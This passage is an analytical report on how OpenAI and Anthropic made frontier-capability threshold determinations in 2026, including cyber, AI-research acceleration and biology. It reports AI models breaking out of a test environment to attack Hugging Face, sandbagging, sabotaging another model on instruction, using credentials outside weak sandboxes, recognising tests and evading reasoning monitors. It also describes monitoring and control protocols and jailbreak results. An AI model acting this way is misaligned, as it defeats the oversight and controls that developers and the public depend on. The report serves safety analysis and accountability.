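These results would be a serious objection if OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but it wrote that it was treating the model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". The results do not undermine that claim, because OpenAI had relied on test failures to keep earlier models below the threshold and could no longer do so for GPT-5.3-Codex.

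OpenAI's public statements were less careful. The launch announcement, as quoted by Fortune (2026), referred to a lack of "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, which is only one of the two ways a model can qualify as High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model had High capability, rather than designated it High as a precaution.

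### What High required and what OpenAI provided

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework lists four things:

- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard;
- safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard, for release outside the company;
- safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard, for large-scale use inside the company;
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyber defence.

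Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI does not require the third item for models that are High in biology, but added it for cybersecurity because a model with strong hacking skills might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control all the model's other risks.

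OpenAI gave the most detail on its safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse requests for harmful actions such as stealing credentials, and built a two-stage monitor like the one for biology. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, if the monitor detects risky activity, the company can send the traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considers less capable at cyber tasks. Users who often need advanced functions must verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Other logged-in users have these functions by default, subject to monitoring.

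This approach is looser than the one for biology, where OpenAI withholds detailed practical help from the public. OpenAI argues that penetration testers and other defenders need the same techniques as attackers, and that these capabilities will spread quickly anyway.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage of the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually risky, compared with 64.7% for the equivalent biology monitor on its own difficult set. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers.

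Outside red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones in 1,375 hours. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for risky content that the monitor had missed, and they confirmed 132 cases. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks its red-teamers found were not a reason to delay the launch, because an attacker would also have to avoid account-level monitoring and bans.

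OpenAI again described its security controls only briefly and in general terms. The description refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI seems to have carried it over from an earlier card. As in that card, OpenAI did not claim that the controls met the High standard.

The third requirement caused a dispute. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterward. It admitted that this monitoring could not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal safeguards report on internal use. In a note, it added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that every model classed as High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards, whereas OpenAI had meant only those that also had long-range autonomy. It planned to make this explicit in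 a future version.

### The complaint under California's SB 53

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the model's release. The law had taken effect in January, so this was potentially its first test. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own rules and change them as needed.

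OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The dispute depends on where the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the framework. OpenAI uses it when describing the risk, to explain how a model might escape its controls. The list of required safeguards doesn't contain that condition, and it includes protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use of a High model.

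The plainer reading favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI's has some merit, since the safeguard presumably exists to address the risk described beside it, and that risk depends on both capabilities. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, reports that the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic of self-assessment by AI companies, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also announced its interpretation in the same document as the release instead of revising the framework first.

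Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, especially since its previous, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's own evidence adds to the doubt. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

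The definitions of the two capabilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI had just written that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate complete cyber operations, so it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer, though it did not do so in the card, that an automated operation still begins with a person choosing the target, and that long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

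OpenAI's other reason for accepting the risk was that it had no evidence that the model tended to misbehave in these ways. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, largely supported this and found low rates of covert action. However, the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions and sometimes reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When Apollo instructed it to sabotage another model, its average best-of-ten score was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do.

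### Official action

California's attorney general enforces the law, but his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher pointed out that no independent body settles such disputes before a release, and that the maximum penalty is small for a company valued at $730 billion.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different event, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on it.

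The allegations nevertheless concern the same weakness as the February complaint. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The attack does not prove that OpenAI broke the law in February with an earlier model, but it does show that the disputed safeguard was meant to reduce a real risk.

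### Whether a precautionary designation binds the developer

The framework's requirements apply to models that cross a threshold, and OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed one. OpenAI could have called its actions voluntary, but it wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and told users that the designation "requires additional safeguards". Its answer to the Midas Project's complaint would have been the same for a model confirmed as High, because it argued that High models need protection against misalignment only if they also have long-range autonomy. Neither side suggested that a precautionary designation creates weaker duties than a confirmed one, so the complaint did not test that legal question.

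A court that read the framework literally might find that a precautionary designation does not require OpenAI to apply the safeguards. OpenAI might still be liable for what it said about the safeguards, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance. For example, a company could violate the law by announcing that it has activated the High safeguards when it has left one out.

The designation restricted OpenAI less than the label suggests. OpenAI lacked conclusive tests for both cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It assumed that the cybersecurity capability might be present and applied safeguards it had spent months building. But it assumed that the autonomy capability was absent, so it did not have to produce a safeguards report that, by its own account, its monitoring could not yet support.

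### Later models

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as High in cybersecurity. It did not declare any model Critical until Astra in September, so GPT-5.6, released in July, remained below that level. The status of its most advanced internal models was already in dispute by then. After the attack on Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved appeared to have met the Critical criteria.

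The Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations of SB 53, this time over the company's separate document on legal requirements, published in May. That document calls for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report by Fortune, the group could not find those levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI again said it complied with the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

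## Claude models declared below a threshold with stated uncertainty, 2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic declared successive Claude models below its threshold for automated AI research, although they had nearly saturated the tests meant to show they were below it. When OpenAI's cybersecurity tests could similarly no longer show that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High threshold, the company instead treated the model as High. In June 2026, Anthropic also declared a model below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, while admitting that the judgement was much less clear than earlier ones.

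### Staff opinion in place of tests

Developers worry that automated AI research could create a feedback loop in which models speed up the work that produces their successors. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. The lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy concerned a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

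By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic could no longer rely as easily on the simplest evidence that a model was below its AI research threshold, failure at software tasks lasting a few hours. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, copies a social media thread in which Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation. Anthropic had also asked heavy users of the model how much it increased their output. The median answer was a factor of 2 and the mean was above 3, so a few people must have given much higher figures.

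Wijk thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research in the near future. He had less doubt about Anthropic's conclusion, because he suspected that the staff's figures were inflated and that models still could not work alone for long.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's case that the model posed little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and concluded from this that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Claude model automating research of any kind was very low.

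METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The small sample is one limit. Even if all 16 people had answered that the model could not replace a junior researcher, and they were a random draw from the staff, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The other problems are worse, because asking more people the same question would not fix them.

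METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A model that cannot replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster, and a survey about replacing junior staff would not measure that speedup.

As a precaution, Anthropic prepared a separate Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, which covered both the risk that the model might undermine the company's work and the safeguards against that risk. The company tied the report to compliance with its policy, so declaring the model below the threshold did not end its scrutiny of the risk.

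### Doubling the pace of research

In 2026, Anthropic also began to assess whether its models had doubled the speed of its overall progress in AI research. This covers the case METR had raised, because a speed-up counts even if people still do part of the work. By the end of the year, a model could meet the threshold either by fully automating AI research or by doubling its pace.

The pace of research is harder to test than a model's skill at a task. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude, so the company has to estimate it.

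In spring 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a larger and more capable model, was below the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". A reader quoted that passage in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis. Anthropic's most important evidence was its daily use of the model, which did not seem close to being able to replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

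Anthropic also tracked progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score by statistically estimating question difficulty and model ability together. Scores had risen steadily across earlier Claude models, but Mythos Preview was clearly above that trend. If AI had caused the jump, the feedback loop might already have started.

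According to the system card, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic was confident that human research explained the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance were sensitive, though outside reviewers received more of them.

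The interviews could show that earlier models had not produced Mythos Preview, but not how Mythos Preview would affect the development of its successors. Any such effect would appear only months later.

Anthropic's separate argument about the future depended on how much productivity gains speed up research. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Staff had reported a gain of about four times, so the estimate implies that a gain of 40 times would be needed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that if productivity means something like the speed of each person's work, a gain of 40 times would much more than double the pace.

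Suppose the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If the exponent is 0.4, a gain of less than six times is enough to double the pace. The exponent depends on how far research is limited by computing power and other things that faster workers cannot supply, and nobody has measured it well.

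Anthropic sounded more confident when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It wrote that on automated AI research, the model remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend of improvement. Tests by METR were consistent with this. However, the comparison with engineers addresses whether the model could replace them, not whether it was making them much faster.

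### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

By mid-2026, the average contributor at Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before. METR (2026) worked out what this implied for researchers, who also do work other than coding. It used two equations:

- U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
- M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the overall gain in a researcher's output, and M is the rise in code output, here 8. The speed-up on each hour of coding is g, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other kinds of research work.

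Nobody knows σ precisely, but METR noticed that it has little effect on U when M is 8. Changing σ affects U in two opposite ways, which nearly cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 when σ is 1 and 2.9 when σ is 2. The share of time spent on coding matters much more. If it was a quarter instead of a half, and σ is 1, U falls to about 1.7.

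Eight times as much code may therefore mean that researchers get two or three times as much done. The effect on overall progress is probably smaller still, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

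Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

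In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had chosen to disclose, though he found some of it alarming. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that, on the pace of research, the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

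The doubling test made this harder for outsiders to detect. They can check a test of skill by giving the same model similar tasks, but to check how fast Anthropic's research is moving, they need results for unreleased models, staff interviews and records of computing power, all of which the company controls.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR got access to much of this information between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training and computing data, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. It then submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR published the shortened version on 5 November.

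METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. That range was a judgement based on all the evidence, while the narrower estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) came from AECI scores alone.

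Anthropic's earlier estimates had been lower. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The faster trend began only in October 2025, so there was just a year of data on it, and a few strong models could change the estimate considerably.

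METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stressed that this share was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff said they used the models mainly as assistants and that the models did not yet make major contributions on their own.

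The estimate could be too high because the AECI covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automated more of its research. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

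Staff reported much larger gains than the benchmark scores suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that people using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

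The figures in circulation measure different things:

| What is measured | Compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced per contributor, mid-2026 | An earlier period | 8 |
| Staff's own rating of their productivity, October 2026 | Working without AI | About 12 |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | Growth before October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
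| Anthropic's threshold for research progress | The pace without AI | 2 |

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would make the risk worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

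METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the estimate is unlikely to reflect a prior belief that one was under way.

### The determination for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR published its report. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold because using it did not speed up Anthropic's overall AI research "by a factor of 2".

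Mowshowitz objected that the system card's numbers did not support this. The card reported a speed-up of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of the 100 re-estimates behind that figure were 2 or more. He argued that a company with these numbers could not rule out a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

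Anthropic had earlier treated the rise in AECI scores with Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, but it wrote in the new card that a "change of slope" described the trend better. This weakens the argument from spring, because one human discovery could explain a single jump, while a lasting increase in pace fits better with an ongoing cause. AI assistance is one possible cause of this kind.

The strongest defence of Anthropic's decision is that the threshold concerns the speed-up caused by AI, while 1.88 measures the speed-up from all causes. METR's figures allow a rough correction. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other causes account for the remaining 0.18, and without AI the pace would be 1.18. The speed-up from AI is then 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

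The same correction reduces Anthropic's interval to about 1.4 to 1.8, entirely below 2. It lowers METR's upper figure only from 3 to about 2.1, so a doubling remains possible on the wider range.

But the 80% share is a guess, and if AI caused all of the increase, no correction applies. Anthropic's staff were also already using AI during the comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI had made progress 10% faster during that period, the corrected figure would rise from 1.6 to about 1.7. So Anthropic could reasonably think a doubling was unlikely, but the evidence was too uncertain to rule it out.

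It is also unclear which model the figures describe. METR's headline estimate included an internal system it called Model 4. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the previous system, Model 3, and METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He suggested that Anthropic might have deliberately weakened the model to keep it under the threshold, but he offered no direct evidence, and developers change models before release for many other reasons.

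METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, the previous release, on tasks with verifiable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain about this. It also relayed Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz thought METR had been able to run few tests of its own.

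Claude Mythos 5.2's test results are harder to interpret because the model expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. Anthropic put it in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, and it used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could mean that the model was better behaved or that it more often recognised a test. Anthropic acknowledged that the suspicion made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

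### Meeting the threshold by expectation

A day after the release, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold after all. The statement appeared in an update to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to the passage Mowshowitz quoted, the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a certain degree of acceleration. Anthropic based its finding on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for later models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

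Both statements can be true, since Anthropic could believe that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace of its research and that a later model would. But the company's expectations can hardly have changed much overnight, so it must have held nearly the same view when it released the model. Someone who read only the system card's conclusion would have been misled about that view.

The emphasis may differ because the audiences are different. A system card supports a decision to release a particular model, while a company that sells shares risks legal trouble if it omits information that matters to investors. McCandlish had promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

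The words "or expect" make the threshold more cautious in one respect, because Anthropic does not have to wait for a doubling to appear in the data. Anthropic says in the filing that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. But the wording does not specify what the company should do when it neither observes nor expects a doubling and cannot rule one out.

Anthropic's 2025 policy would have treated the threshold as crossed in that case. Under that rule, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, whose uplift was about 90% of the company's cutoff. The uncorrected speed-up for Mythos 5.2 was 94% of the way to 2. The corrected speed-up was about 80% of the way, which falls between the result for Opus 4 and the 61% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had cleared.

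The comparison is loose because the two quantities have different scales and sources. Still, under the 2025 policy, it would have been hard to defend a rule-out if the estimate's interval included the threshold. If Anthropic had kept that standard, failing to rule out a doubling would have meant having a plausible estimate of the AI-driven speed-up that reached 2, and METR's range already included such an estimate.

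### OpenAI's determination for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite result on its own threshold later in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI had released outside the company, but OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier.

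OpenAI determined that Astra had the capability, rather than designating it as a precaution. It did not say that it lacked definitive evidence, as it had for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold "rather than dodging", in pointed contrast to his criticism of Anthropic.

The two companies' thresholds differ, so the decisions do not show that one model was more capable or that one company was more honest. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined High capability in self-improvement as an effect equivalent to giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model can have that effect without doubling the pace of the company's overall research. METR's equations illustrate how researchers can become several times more productive while overall progress speeds up much less.

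Mythos 5.2 would probably also have qualified under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's staff described their models as assistants that made them far more productive, which is close to the definition. But OpenAI had been rewriting its framework since August, so it may have applied different wording in November.

OpenAI's lower bar is easier to apply because a company can recognise a helpful assistant from its use inside the company, and does not have to calculate how fast research would have gone without it. But the finding provides less information about the feedback loop itself, and would leave the company well short of knowing whether its progress had doubled.

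OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring and its checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz doubted this would be enough in the cases that matter most. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. These weaknesses are serious because OpenAI believes the model can speed up AI research, and the company relies partly on such monitoring to catch a model that sabotages that work.

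### Novel biological weapons

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, the successor to the threshold that prompted the Opus 4 precaution. The open decisions in 2026 concerned CB-2.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but did not regard this as enough to place the model at CB-2. The deciding factor must have been how much the model helps with something truly new, rather than how much it speeds up capable people.

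For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams that included experts to work with the model on two scenarios. Each had 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours. Graders scored the resulting reports and estimated how long it would have taken to produce the same work without the model. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the card:

| Measure | Result with Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report to date | 3 out of 10 |
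| Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it, first scenario | 13 of 16 |
| Participants who said this, second scenario | 14 of 16 |

The time estimates suggest a large benefit. If the teams used all sixteen hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about seven times as fast. The estimate in days was also almost 80% higher than for Opus 5.5. But these figures depend on the graders' judgement, whereas Anthropic measured uplift in the 2025 planning trial against a control group. The participants' answers have the same weakness as the staff surveys on AI research, because people find it hard to judge what they would have managed without help.

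The feasibility scores suggest the opposite, because a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 is little closer to a weapon. Anthropic also reported that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant literature and overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

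These weaknesses matter especially for CB-2, because someone attempting a new weapon cannot rely on published work alone and must judge which ideas are worth pursuing. They matter less if the user is an expert who can supply that judgement. The highest-scoring report came from a team of specialists, which suggests that users' expertise still affected the outcome, although one team is not enough to establish this. Some teams also had operational problems that may have come from the software around the model, so better software might have produced better results.

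Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 should not count as CB-2 and thought this modest improvement was unlikely to have taken it over the threshold, but he asked what higher number would have. The results he quotes do not include Anthropic's answer. One report that scored 5 out of 10 on feasibility might have been enough, or several such reports, or a score of 3 from people without specialist knowledge. The graders might also have had to find that the teams had produced something new.

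If Anthropic does not set a cutoff score in advance, it can describe almost any result as an increase that still falls short of the threshold. It did publish cutoffs for its planning trial in 2025. Its current reluctance is understandable, since nobody knows what feasibility score corresponds to a real danger. But a company can still commit to a score at which it would treat the question as open, without claiming that the score proves a danger.

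Mowshowitz also doubted that comparing each model with the last would catch a dangerous one in time. OpenAI had acted on this worry with ChatGPT agent. In November, OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology rather than raising it to Critical, the company's nearest equivalent to CB-2. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved the Critical label, but was "not so confident" that it didn't.

Safeguards on Anthropic's models reduce how much depends on whether the models meet the CB-2 threshold, though not equally for all users. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5. Mythos is more permissive, and organisations can apply to use it for biology through a verification programme. A CB-2 designation would require protections over a wider set of uses than CB-1 does, so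 it would probably matter most for these approved users, who are also the most likely to have the expertise that the model lacks.

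## Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a Critical designation, August and September 2026

In most earlier cases, the doubt about a model stayed open or ended with little explanation. Google, for example, took three and a half months to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, much faster and published more of its reasons. It announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and 25 days later, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the threshold.

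### The two conditions for Critical

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex in February. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maintainers don't know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
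- It can devise a new strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The first condition is easier to demonstrate. Experts can give a model a copy of a well-defended browser in a laboratory and check whether its exploit works. For the second, nobody can safely let a model attack a real organisation, and someone would also have to judge whether its strategy was new. The first condition is still open to dispute, because OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong their defences must be.

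OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, even one the company never plans to release. Doubt about whether a model is Critical therefore immediately affects the company's own research.

### What OpenAI did while the question was open

OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before it published the statement, after a few days of testing. It cited "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" and the assessments of experts. It also described the steps it was taking:

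- It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- It began moving work into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights.
- It monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, with systems that read the model's written reasoning and could call in staff to interrupt it.
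- It planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, and to advise outside testers on how to run risky tests securely.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI also did not write that it was "treating" the model as Critical, the wording it had used for High. The company immediately specified new controls and let work that met them continue, rather than halting all development. This was a partial precautionary designation, although OpenAI didn't call it one.

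OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the new monitoring in more detail. Detectors checked the model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alerted the safety, security and research teams. The teams had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. This rule defaults to caution when there is doubt, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did for whole models.

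OpenAI required this monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all reinforcement learning (RL, in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that used tools. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### How much of the slowdown was due to Astra

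OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns.

The "cannot rule out" finding was only part of the reason. OpenAI had already restricted its research after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that attack. In the week of the Astra statement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

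OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause varied. Its August post cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI told reporters, according to Fortune, that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, it said the pause followed the attack and was meant to harden its training systems. Only the pause on non-compliant Astra work and the wider monitoring clearly resulted from the doubt about Astra.

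OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not report that anyone outside the company had checked the new controls first. When it publicly designated Astra as Critical four days after the restart, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The perfect score and the leaked test

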